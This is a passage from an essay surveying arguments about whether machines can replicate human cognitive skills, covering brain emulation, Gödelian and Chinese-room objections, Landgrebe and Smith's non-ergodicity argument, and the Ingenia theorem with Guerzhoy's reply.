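The argument about human skills doesn't require that every physical system can be simulated. It requires only that whatever in the brain matters to the skill can be, and an approximation is probably enough. Nerve cells are noisy, the brain's temperature drifts during the day, and a mathematician can still do mathematics after drinking coffee. A skill that survives all this can't depend on a voltage being exact to fifteen decimal places. Small errors in a simulation might still grow, so that a simulated novelist soon wrote different sentences from the real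 one. But the real novelist would also have written different sentences if she had slept badly, and the book might have been just as good.

### Copying a brain

Chalmers turns these ideas into what he calls the emulation argument. Its premises are that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long (within centuries), and that if they emulate it, there will be AI, which he defines as artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. He concludes that there will be AI before long, unless something such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest stops people from using this ability. This goes further than the argument about what is possible in principle, because it predicts that people will succeed.

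Chalmers uses "emulation" to mean simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He takes the term from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose 2008 report *Whole Brain Emulation* proposed scanning a brain, interpreting the scan to work out what each part does, and running the result on a computer. Nobody knew how much detail the simulation would need, and the computing power required depends enormously on the answer. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated about 10¹⁸ calculations per second for a network of simplified nerve cells, 10²² for the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell, and 10⁴³ for the random movements of single molecules. The fastest supercomputers of 2025 could perform a little over 10¹⁸. If simplified cells are enough, fast enough computers already exist, but researchers don't yet know what to run on them.

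*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation research into recording the brain's activity, reconstructing its structure and simulating it. Reconstruction has moved fastest. In 2024 researchers published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 nerve cells and more than 50 million connections. In 2025 others published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and takes up more than a million cubic millimetres.

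Mapping a brain is not the same as emulating it, however. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 nerve cells in 1986, and nearly forty years later nobody could reproduce the worm's full range of behaviour from it. The wiring alone doesn't show how strongly each cell affects the next, or what the chemicals that drift between cells are doing. But even crude simulations can be informative. Philip Shiu, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, and other researchers built a model of the fly's brain from its wiring and very simple artificial nerve cells, and correctly predicted which cells take part in feeding and grooming. This is some evidence that parts of a brain's contribution to behaviour don't depend on molecular detail, but it doesn't show that the same is true of skills such as writing novels.

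### Is a physical system really doing the work?

René Descartes held that the mind is a separate, non-physical thing that acts on the body. If he was right, and if nothing physical could do what the mind does, then the first premise is false and a perfect copy of a novelist's brain might write nothing. Chalmers thinks a view like this may be the most important objection left once the others have been answered.

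A non-physical mind would have to make nerve cells fire when physical causes alone would not. Neuroscientists have recorded the activity of nerve cells for about a century without finding any such effect, though they have never recorded every cell in a working human brain. The medical evidence that brain damage impairs the mind is weaker than it looks, because a dualist can answer that the damage hampers the mind as a broken piano hampers a pianist. But the dualist must still explain where and how the mind acts on the brain.

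Many modern dualists avoid this difficulty because they accept that behaviour has physical causes, even though they deny that consciousness is physical. They can therefore accept the first premise as it stands. Chalmers is a dualist of roughly this sort. A computer might also be able to simulate a non-physical mind that did act on the brain, if it did so according to regular laws.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

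The most precise objection to the digital version is that mathematicians can do something no computer can. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued for this in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. Both start from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of elementary arithmetic leaves some true statement about numbers unproved. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism*, an essay by opponents of computational theories of the mind, sets out the argument in steps. It works for statements that a particular program will never stop, and in those terms it goes roughly as follows:

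1. Suppose that a program *M* lists exactly those statements of this kind that an ideal mathematician could prove.
2. Write a program *P* that runs *M* and watches the list. If the statement "*P* will never stop" appears, *P* stops. Otherwise it runs for ever.
3. If the statement did appear, *P* would stop and *M* would have listed a falsehood. So if *M* lists only truths, the statement never appears, *P* runs for ever, and the statement is true.
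4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning. She knows that *M* lists only truths, so she concludes that *P* will never stop.
5. She has now proved something that *M* doesn't list, which contradicts the starting assumption. Since *M* could have been any program, no program matches her.

The standard reply is that she isn't entitled to step 4. She has proved that *if* *M* lists only truths, then *P* will never stop, and a computer can prove that too. To conclude that *P* will never stop, she needs to know that *M* never lists a falsehood. But *M* lists whatever she can prove, so she would need to know that her own reasoning never goes wrong. Gödel's second theorem is that no consistent formal system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If she is equivalent to such a system, she can't prove her own consistency either, and the argument gives no independent reason to think that she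 can.

Confidence in an argument's premises isn't enough to show that they are true. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be plainly true. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the axioms led to a contradiction.

Penrose replies to the point about mistakes that people can correct their errors on reflection, whereas a formal system is stuck with its limits, and that the ability to recognise sound reasoning is a precondition of doing mathematics at all. Mathematicians do correct their errors, but it doesn't follow that what remains is free of contradiction, let alone that anybody could prove it. A program can also imitate this reflection by repeatedly assuming that its earlier reasoning was sound and drawing new conclusions. That program still has a blind spot of its own, and whether a person could always see past it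 is the original question again. Against Professional Philosophy, though sympathetic to Lucas and Penrose, concedes that the argument "hinges on strong epistemic assumptions about ideal human mathematical insight".

Even if the argument worked, it would not refute the wider version of the physicalist argument. Penrose thinks that the brain is a physical system that uses some quantum process no computer can simulate. Chalmers replies that people might then build a machine that uses the same process. The process would have to involve new physics, since Deutsch's quantum computer can't calculate anything that a Turing machine can't. Deutsch also doubts that the brain relies on quantum computation of any sort. It is also hard to say which practical skill a machine would lack without the process. Human mathematicians have proved only finitely many theorems, and for any finite list of theorems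 there is a program that prints them all with their proofs.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising AI in the 1960s, doubted that computers could match people because people get through everyday life using bodily skill and a feel for the situation, which nobody can write down as rules. He was probably right about people, but a computer could still simulate the brain of someone who follows no rules, just as it can simulate the weather by following rules even though the air follows none. Chalmers adds that Dreyfus's view allows for the brain to be another kind of mechanism, such as a neural network. Language models are an example of such a mechanism, since nobody wrote down the rules of good English for them.

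### Performing without understanding

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a huge book of rules. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shape, copies out the ones the book prescribes, and passes back answers that a native speaker might have given. He still doesn't understand the questions or the answers. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand anything merely by running a program, because it too only manipulates symbols by their shape.

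Searle's own view, which he called biological naturalism, is that understanding and consciousness are features of brain activity, as digestion is a feature of stomach activity. On this view, simulating a brain doesn't produce thought, just as simulating a stomach doesn't digest food. Searle did think that a brain could be simulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that a digital computer could "demonstrably" simulate the brain's operations, but it objects that he was relying on the Church-Turing thesis, which doesn't show this.

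The Chinese room therefore fails as an objection to the third premise. Searle stipulates that the people outside get answers as good as a native speaker's, and denies only that anything in the room understands them. Chalmers disagrees, holding that a system with the same internal computational structure as a person would have the important inner aspects of a mind. But he sets this dispute aside by measuring intelligence entirely by what a system does.

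The comparison with digestion also fails for a large class of skills. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but Rapaport points out that a program that writes music in the style of Bach produces real music, whatever its quality. The same applies whenever the product is information, such as a proof, a diagnosis or a novel. When the product is physical, as in surgery, the computer needs a body. Searle's objection still holds when the inner state is what matters. For example, someone who wants a friend to grieve with her may not accept a machine that only acts as though it were grieving.

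Some critics claim that machines' lack of understanding will show in their performance. Bishop argues that computers make the mistakes they do because computation can't produce any understanding. In 2020 he said this was why machines had made almost no progress in applying knowledge from one field to another. Because this is a claim about what machines can do, it can be tested against later systems. A single language model can now write software, prove theorems and discuss a poem, which is evidence against Bishop's claim. Either such systems understand something, or machines can do much more without understanding than he supposed.

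### Landgrebe and Smith's objections

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith accept the first premise, that people are entirely physical, and describe their position as a version of strict materialism. But in October 2026 they argued that the physicalist argument "establishes nothing" against their claim that AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith start with a version of the argument that relies on quantum mechanics. A closed physical system changes over a time *t* according to the operator *U*(*t*) = e^(−*iHt*/*ħ*), where *H*, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energies and interactions and *ħ* is a constant of nature. The brain is a physical system, so by the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle a universal quantum computer can simulate its changes to any desired precision. They object that the principle is only a conjecture, that nobody could obtain the equations and the starting state, and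 that a simulated brain would not amount to a model of an open world.

They are right that the principle is a conjecture. They add that modern physics doesn't support it, because physicists have good models only for artificial or highly idealised situations. That shows how little physicists can model so far, but it isn't evidence that some process in the brain is beyond any computer. They don't claim that the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. The wider version of the argument doesn't need the principle.

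The objection about equations and starting states is much stronger. A brain contains roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. Simulating it from the bottom up would require *H* and the complete quantum state at some moment. Writing down the general quantum state of just 300 particles with two possible states each takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, about 10⁹⁰, which is more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer might hold such a state without writing it down, but someone would still have to determine it, and quantum mechanics doesn't allow anyone to read an unknown state completely from a single copy. This seems to rule out copying a particular brain particle by particle.

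But matching a skill doesn't require such a copy. Mathematicians can all do long division, even though the quantum state of their brains differs from person to person and from moment to moment. Whatever they share must be far less detailed than a list of particles. A machine may not need to share even that. Chess programs beat every human player, although nobody measured a grandmaster's brain to build them, and developers trained language models on text without writing equations to describe the people who wrote it.

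Landgrebe and Smith grant that computers can run partial models of complex systems, and they count language models among these, as models of mostly correct syntax. But they deny that anyone can model the total behaviour of a human brain. They think that cognition needs the whole system to be working, and point out that intoxication or illness in one part is enough to do harm. This shows that a human brain needs those processes, but not that anything with the same skill would need them, just as petrol cars need spark plugs but electric cars don't.

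The reply about skills has a weakness too, because it relies on an unproven assumption. Machines can play chess and do long division without copying a brain, but extending this to every human skill means assuming that each one can be reproduced without details that nobody can obtain. The assumption looks reasonable, since evolution produced brains without anybody having a mathematical model of one, and machines keep acquiring skills without copying brains. Landgrebe and Smith reject it because they think that no model, whether written by hand or produced by training, can cope with the non-ergodic processes of real life, in which the average along one history can differ from the average over all possible histories.

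Landgrebe and Smith's remaining objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events, and would not be a model that predicts an open environment. That is true, but a real brain isn't such a model either. People can't forecast most of what will happen to them next week, yet they mostly manage, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves define intelligence as responding adequately to unforeseen situations without preparation. A simulated brain that received the same signals as a real one and reacted the same way would manage equally well, and its inability to predict the world would be no more disqualifying than a person's.

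Much of the disagreement is about what "could build" means in the second premise. If it means only that the laws of physics permit an artefact that does the brain's work, the premise is very hard to deny, and Landgrebe and Smith write that simulability in principle is compatible with their position. If it means that people could find out how to make one, the premise needs support from the history of engineering as well as from physics, and they reject this stronger claim. The argument therefore gives good reason to think that matching any human skill is possible in principle, but weaker reason to think that people will ever manage it.

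### Date, cost and method

The argument's premises don't imply when human cognition will be replicated. In 2010 Chalmers thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but put the chance of it before 2100 at more than half. In the essay published by the Oxford Martin School two years later, Deutsch wrote that AGI "must be possible" because of the universality of computation, but also that the field had made no progress whatever in six decades. He rightly saw no contradiction between these claims. He thought it plausible that a single idea was missing, which could arrive in any year or never.

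It is also unclear how much time, energy and computing power a machine would need to replicate human cognition. Deutsch's claim is about what a program could do "given enough time and memory", so a machine that took a million years over each chapter of a book would satisfy it. The brain shows that a physical system can have human skills while running on only 20 watts, but a digital computer might need vastly more to do the same work. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain is 10²⁵ times higher if the simulation has to model single molecules than if simplified nerve cells are enough.

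Someone can accept the argument and still expect present methods to fail, as Deutsch did. He called it futile to think of an AGI as a machine for turning experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas, and compared this with treating infections by balancing the bodily humours. Developers now train language models in much that way, partly with rewards for good answers. Such models have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades, which counts against his account of why the field was stuck but does not affect his argument from physics. The same methods may eventually match every human skill, or they may stall at some skills that need a different kind of machine. The three premises are compatible with either outcome.

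## Arguments that human behaviour cannot be modelled or learned by a machine

Someone can accept that the brain is a physical system and still think that nobody will ever build its equal, because nobody could find out what to build. Two recent arguments try to prove this mathematically. According to one, no mathematical model can describe human behaviour well enough for engineers to reproduce it. According to the other, an algorithm would need an impossibly long time to learn human behaviour from examples. Neither argument depends on the speed of today's computers, so if either is sound, faster computers won't help much.

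### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which first appeared in 2022, define AGI as AI that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes about as well as people do with the problems of the world around them. Slightly simplified, their argument is:

1. The only way to engineer an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
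2. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term and list seven properties of complex systems. For example, such systems gain and lose parts, draw energy from outside, respond differently in different surroundings, and can turn a tiny difference at the start into a large one later. The weather and every living thing are complex in this sense, but a nuclear reactor in normal operation isn't, because engineers can predict what it will do.

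Landgrebe and Smith apply their conclusion to any software anyone might ever invent, and even to general intelligence at the level of a crow. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They say they mainly use "impossible" in its mathematical sense, as when mathematicians say that no algorithm can solve the halting problem.

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith never give a proof of that kind. He separates the claim that no *known* mathematics can model complex systems from the claim that no mathematics ever could. Most of the book's evidence is about why each existing method falls short, so it supports only the first claim. For the second, Landgrebe and Smith say that the discovery needed would have to be more far-reaching than calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought it would never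 come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and adds that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either. He seems to be right, because no law rules out every possible model of a brain in the way that the laws of thermodynamics rule out every perpetual motion machine.

### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

In their October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith give the argument a more precise form, using one of the seven properties. A process is *ergodic* if the average along one long history equals the average over all the histories the process could have had. Dice are a simple example. If you throw one die a million times, you get almost the same average as a million people who throw one die each. For a quantity *X* that changes over time, the condition is:

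> (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* → E[*X*] as *T* grows

The left side is the average along one history up to time *T*, and E[*X*] is the average over all possible histories. A process is *non-ergodic* if the two averages differ, or if the average along one history does not converge.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round either raises a player's wealth by 50 percent or cuts it by 40 percent, with equal probability. The average wealth of all players therefore grows by 5 percent a round. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses, and one win and one loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a loss of about 5 percent a round.

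If everyone starts with $100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few extremely lucky ones account for most of the average. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge her likely result.

### From non-ergodic to unlearnable

Landgrebe and Smith then argue that non-ergodic behaviour defeats machine learning:

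1. Human intelligence, and the world in which people use it, are non-ergodic.
2. Good performance in training guarantees good performance later only if the later data come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often as before.
3. With a non-ergodic process, the later data come from a different distribution.
4. So no learned model can be adequate to human behaviour.

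The second step comes from the standard theory of machine learning. An algorithm adjusts a model *f* to reduce its average error on *n* training examples, where *xᵢ* is an input, *yᵢ* is the right answer and ℓ measures how far off the model is:

> Training error = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

Users care about the expected error on new cases. With enough examples and suitable precautions, the training error is a good estimate of it, provided that the new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. If they don't, the theory gives no such guarantee. For example, a model that learned to recognise tumours from one hospital's scans may do badly on scans from another hospital's scanner.

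The third step is wrong as a general claim. Suppose someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time and one that does so 10 percent of the time, then tosses the chosen coin for ever. The average over all possible histories is 50 percent heads, but the average along any one history is 90 or 10 percent, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet anyone who watches the first 20 tosses will almost certainly know which coin it is, and can then predict each toss with 90 percent accuracy. Peters's gamble is also easy to learn, because after a few hundred rounds an observer would know both multipliers and roughly how often each comes up, and could work out how the average wealth across players and the wealth of a typical player change over time.

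Landgrebe and Smith half concede this. They say that the gamble's simplicity "does not generalise to real complex systems", which lack its regularity (recurrent patterns). That may be true, but then the argument depends on how irregular human behaviour is, which can't be determined from the definition of ergodicity. Much human behaviour is regular. For example, people mostly follow the grammar of their language, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models have captured most of it.

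Their second step is correct, but it implies only that success isn't guaranteed. Distributions do shift, and learned models often get worse when they do, though how much worse depends on the model and the shift. A model can also learn patterns that still hold when the subject changes. For example, a language model given the rules of a board game invented that morning can use what it has learned about how English sentences express rules.

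Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger argument against defenders of neural networks who appeal to the universal approximation theorem. According to this theorem, a network with a single layer of hidden units can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy, if the layer is large enough. These defenders infer that if intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, some network could produce it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem doesn't show that training will find that network, that real situations don't stay within fixed bounds, and that there may be no stable function to approximate. The first reply is enough to defeat the appeal to the theorem, because a network has to be found before anyone can use it.

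### Does a skill require prediction?

Even if nobody can accurately predict a complex system, Landgrebe and Smith still have to show that a machine would need to. They write in their book that inexact predictions are not good enough for an AGI meant to replace people in complex tasks, and that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport answers that human drivers have no such reliability. A self-driving car that causes fewer serious accidents than people do has matched their skill, even if it sometimes crashes in ways that people wouldn't. He also points out that people have to act on partial models too, because a model that left nothing out would be useless for making decisions.

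Landgrebe and Smith responded that their argument does not depend on perfection, and their definition supports this. Under that definition, as quoted by Simon (2024) in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, a model is adequate if it meets a specified set of requirements, and any remaining error is harmless if it makes no difference to those requirements. But the definition makes their argument circular. If the requirement is to operate as well as a surgeon, an adequate model is one that lets a machine do so. The premise that no adequate model is possible is then the same as the conclusion that no machine will match the surgeon.

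Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, finds a similar ambiguity in the claim that people cope with complex systems. Nobody can consistently beat the stock market or forecast the weather a month ahead. If coping means doing as well as somebody with accurate models of such systems, people don't cope. If it means anything less, a computer with rough models might cope too. Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument Simon had set out was flawed, but denied that it was theirs. Their 2026 paper relies on a very similar argument, however, since it contrasts brains, which respond adequately to non-ergodic processes, with mathematical models, which supposedly can't. The contrast is valid only if the same standard of adequacy applies to both.

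Simon also distinguishes a copy of one particular brain from a new system of the same general type. Meteorologists can't predict where a storm will be in a month, but they can simulate storms that form, turn and die out as real ones do. Chaos, the rapid growth of small differences, prevents the long-range forecast but doesn't make the simulated storms less realistic. Likewise, a machine that matches a human skill needs only to be the right type of system, not a copy of a particular brain.

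Landgrebe and Smith reply that, even if engineers aren't copying anyone, they can build a device to meet a requirement only if they have a mathematical model that predicts how the device will behave. Yet in the same replies they accept that no mathematical model describes how a car tyre slows down through friction, and that engineers can use tests instead. Developers of language models also rely on tests, because they can't derive what a model will write from its billions of adjustable values. This is a good reason to worry about safety, because tests can miss things, but it also shows that engineers can build a capable system whose behaviour they can't predict.

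### Would the argument also rule out brains?

A surgeon learns from past patients, with a brain that evolved long before surgery existed, and has no guarantee that the next patient will resemble the last. If learning from the past can't prepare anything for a non-ergodic world, it is hard to see how it prepares surgeons to treat new patients.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that brains can respond adequately to new situations without preparation, and that intelligence is this ability. Following the philosopher Max Scheler, they count behaviour as intelligent only if it suits a situation new to both the species and the individual, and comes suddenly, without trial and error. People sometimes behave like this, but much skilled work wouldn't qualify, since novelists throw away drafts and mathematicians spend months on approaches that fail. A machine could match people at such work without being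 intelligent in Scheler's sense.

The answer also doesn't explain how the brain manages it. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain is a complex system, whereas a computer never is. They don't claim that the brain's behaviour is uncomputable in principle, so its advantage must be that evolution found a working arrangement that engineers will never find, even with learning algorithms. That might be true, but non-ergodicity doesn't show it, because evolution also worked only with what had happened in the past.

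It also isn't clear that computers are limited to simple behaviour. Simon mentions the Game of Life, a program in which each square of a grid turns on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on. The rules fit in a few lines, but often the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such programs merely imitate some of the output of complex systems, but output is what matters when judging whether a machine has a capability.

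### Material absent from training

Landgrebe and Smith do make a testable prediction. They expect that tests that are hard to game, with material that is continually renewed and kept out of training, will show that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

Taken literally, the prediction was already false when it was made. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens, while developers train models on roughly 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ tokens in total. Most of the possible sequences are gibberish, but almost any page written today contains many that were not in any model's training data. Language models routinely answer questions about such pages.

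The prediction is more interesting if "absent" means that the training data contained nothing closely similar. The clearest cases are then previously unsolved problems, and this year language models have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that these proofs combine known techniques. Most human proofs do too, so this reply would narrow the prediction to the rarest human achievements.

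They say it would be a mistake to treat flawed benchmarks as confirmation of their thesis. They also grant that models keep improving on tests that resist contamination, though they call the performance "more modest". Their example was the low scores on SWE-bench Pro at its release, but the best scores had risen steeply by the time they wrote, even allowing for the broken tasks. In a footnote, they describe language models as very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully.

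The claim about crows has held up better. A crow finds food, dodges traffic and raises its young in surroundings that nobody arranged for it, and no machine can yet look after itself like that. We would expect this if Landgrebe and Smith are right, but also if robotics is harder than working with text.

### The Ingenia theorem

The other argument is about how long learning takes. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) assume for the sake of argument that human cognition is a form of computation. They accept that a machine could reproduce it in principle, but deny that anyone could feasibly do so by machine learning. They mainly dispute the claim that AGI is inevitable and close, and conclude that a system built within the next few decades or so is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

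They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, in ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D* of situations and human responses to them. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will. Each situation *s* is a string of *n* zeros and ones, so *n* measures how complicated situations can be. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* contains the ones that a human might show in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which:

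> Probability that *A*(*s*) is in *Bₛ* ≥ |*Bₛ*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, it is 1 percent. The extra term ε(*n*) can be small, but it mustn't shrink faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They set the standard this low to show that even a very poor imitation of people is out of reach.

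To prove that the problem is intractable, they use another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples that each pair a string of *n* bits with a single bit, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a fast program of at most a given length always predicts the single bit correctly from the string, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that deciding which is true is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so far apart. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for many other problems that have defeated computer scientists for decades, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

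The proof then shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method *M*.
2. Give *M* the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, as if the strings were situations and the single bits were human behaviours.
3. Test the program that *M* produces on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, *M* will almost certainly have found one that beats chance. If none does better than a coin toss, *M* can't have found one.
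5. So the best program's score reveals which case is true, and *M* has solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.

If the usual belief about NP-hard problems is right, nobody can do that, so *M* doesn't exist. The researchers call this the Ingenia theorem. They infer that today's AI systems are "decoys" that don't capture human behaviour even approximately, and that anyone who finds a system very human-like hasn't tested it hard enough. They add that engineers can't get round the theorem by building one mental ability at a time, because if they could then combine the parts quickly, they would have a fast way to build the whole.

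### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the error is in the second step of the proof. Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which needn't resemble anything people do. A method could be excellent at learning human behaviour but useless on those examples, in which case the proof would fail.

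The step is valid if *M* has to learn from every distribution that a fast program could generate. Guerzhoy notes that the proof's appendix does include this requirement. But then AI-by-Learning is the problem of learning any function from examples, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method can do that. The theorem is true of this general problem but shows nothing specific about people.

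Guerzhoy shows that the proof would also rule out tasks that machines can learn. Nothing in it depends on the behaviours being human, so one could replace them with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The same reasoning would then "prove" that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, yet neural networks learned to do it well in 2012. He adds that the proof would even rule out learning to tell images of below-average brightness from brighter ones, which is plainly easy.

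He also considers a possible defence, which is that the distribution in the proof isn't completely arbitrary because a fast program must be able to generate it. Van Rooij has suggested that this restriction matters. Guerzhoy answers that it still allows a vast number of distributions that nobody would mistake for human behaviour, such as ones full of strings that break every rule of grammar. Human responses are highly structured; chess players, for example, make legal moves. Photographs are structured too, since they contain edges and objects. A learning method can exploit such structure if it has a suitable *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet, for instance, applied the same detectors for small features to every part of a picture.

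This also undermines the claim that the theorem understates the real difficulty. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task easier in several ways, including by assuming perfect data and setting a low standard. But they also made it harder, perhaps enormously harder, by allowing arbitrary distributions, and nobody has shown that the changes make the task easier overall.

Guerzhoy acknowledges that he does not show that machines can learn human behaviour. The right inductive biases might not exist in any form that people could discover. He also does not claim that AGI is inevitable. On that point he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues, who are right that a trend in benchmark scores does not prove inevitability. But forecasters can call AGI likely without proving that it is inevitable, and the theorem gives them no reason to change their estimates.

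### Worst cases and human skills

Intractability results usually describe the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of places, is NP-hard, yet in 2006 researchers found a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. Guerzhoy gives another example, SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values can make a logical formula true. SAT is NP-complete in general, but a computer can solve it quickly when the formula is a list of conditions that must all hold and each condition involves at most two variables. The general result therefore doesn't show that a particular SAT problem is hard.

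The same gap appears in other arguments. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, a 2026 survey, finds that even the arguments that researchers can state formally are far from being proofs. The two main reasons it gives are that the arguments often rely on worst-case results, which leave the average case open, and that cognitive science is not yet developed enough to supply the missing premises.

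A premise of that kind would have to be about human skills. For the Ingenia theorem, it would have to be that human behaviour includes patterns that are hard to learn, and that a machine needs them to match a human skill. Some human behaviour does include such patterns. If someone encrypts messages with a secret random key, no machine can learn to predict the result from examples. But other people can't predict it either, and a machine with its own key can encrypt messages just as well. Guerzhoy adds that people usually write down the steps of long calculations, and examples that include the steps may be much easier to learn from. Landgrebe and Smith similarly have to show that human skills depend on non-ergodic processes that are hard to learn, because some non-ergodic processes are as easy to learn as a biased coin.

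The theorem also doesn't establish how much computation any particular level of complexity would require. It concerns how the work grows as *n* increases without limit, whereas the situations people deal with are finite. Van Rooij and colleagues say that situations of realistic complexity would take astronomical resources, but NP-hardness alone doesn't imply this. Language models already predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. That success might disappear in more complicated situations, but the theorem doesn't establish at what level of complexity this would happen.

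A machine can also match human skills without behaving like a human. Chess programs win with moves that no human would consider. Developers can train a system on whether its proof is correct or its program runs, without asking whether a person would have written it. AI-by-Learning covers only the imitation of human behaviour, so even a version of the theorem that applied to real people would not rule out this kind of training.

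Another difficulty for the claim that human behaviour is too hard to learn is that children learn to behave like the people around them from a few years of examples. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that everything a human mind does may be tractable. Children can learn this way because evolution has shaped their brains for the job, which gives them a very strong inductive bias. The hard part may therefore be finding the right starting point. Evolution took billions of years to find one, which is some reason to doubt that engineers will do so in the next few decades. But engineers can study brains, learn from an enormous written record and discard bad designs within days, and nobody has yet proved a theorem about how long their search will take.

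## Inferring permanent limits from what present systems cannot do

Most people who say that machines will never do something base the claim on having seen machines fail at it, not on a theorem. Turing (1950) noticed this when he listed things that people said no machine could ever be made to do, such as be kind, have a sense of humour, learn from experience, use words properly or do something really new. He wrote that people usually gave no support for these claims, and he thought they were generalising from the machines they knew. Those machines were ugly, did one narrow job each and were useless for any other, so people assumed that every machine had to be like that. Turing compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

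In 1950, Alan Turing thought that many of the limits people saw in machines came from a lack of storage. Until shortly before then, machines that could store even a thousand digits were very rare, and he thought the complaint that machines lack variety in their behaviour just meant that they couldn't store much. An ordinary phone with 128 gigabytes now holds about 300 million times as much as a machine that stored a thousand digits.

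### When the inference is sound

The reasoning that Turing described goes like this:

> Every machine built so far has failed at task *T*. Therefore every machine that anyone could build will fail at *T*.

It is sometimes reasonable to infer a permanent limit from what present machines cannot do. No steam engine has ever turned all its heat into work, and engineers are right to conclude that none ever will, because they know why steam engines waste heat and the reason applies to heat engines of any design. Someone who argues from the failures of present machines likewise needs an explanation of the failures and a reason to think that future machines will share the cause. In 1950, a shortage of storage explained many failures, but there was no reason to expect the shortage to last.

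People can also easily misjudge the limits of a machine that has already been designed. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had seen no evidence that the engine could learn, but she had no evidence that it couldn't, either. The engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed and a suitable program, it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learns. The failures of the programs people have tried on a computer are therefore weak evidence of its limits.

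### The perceptron

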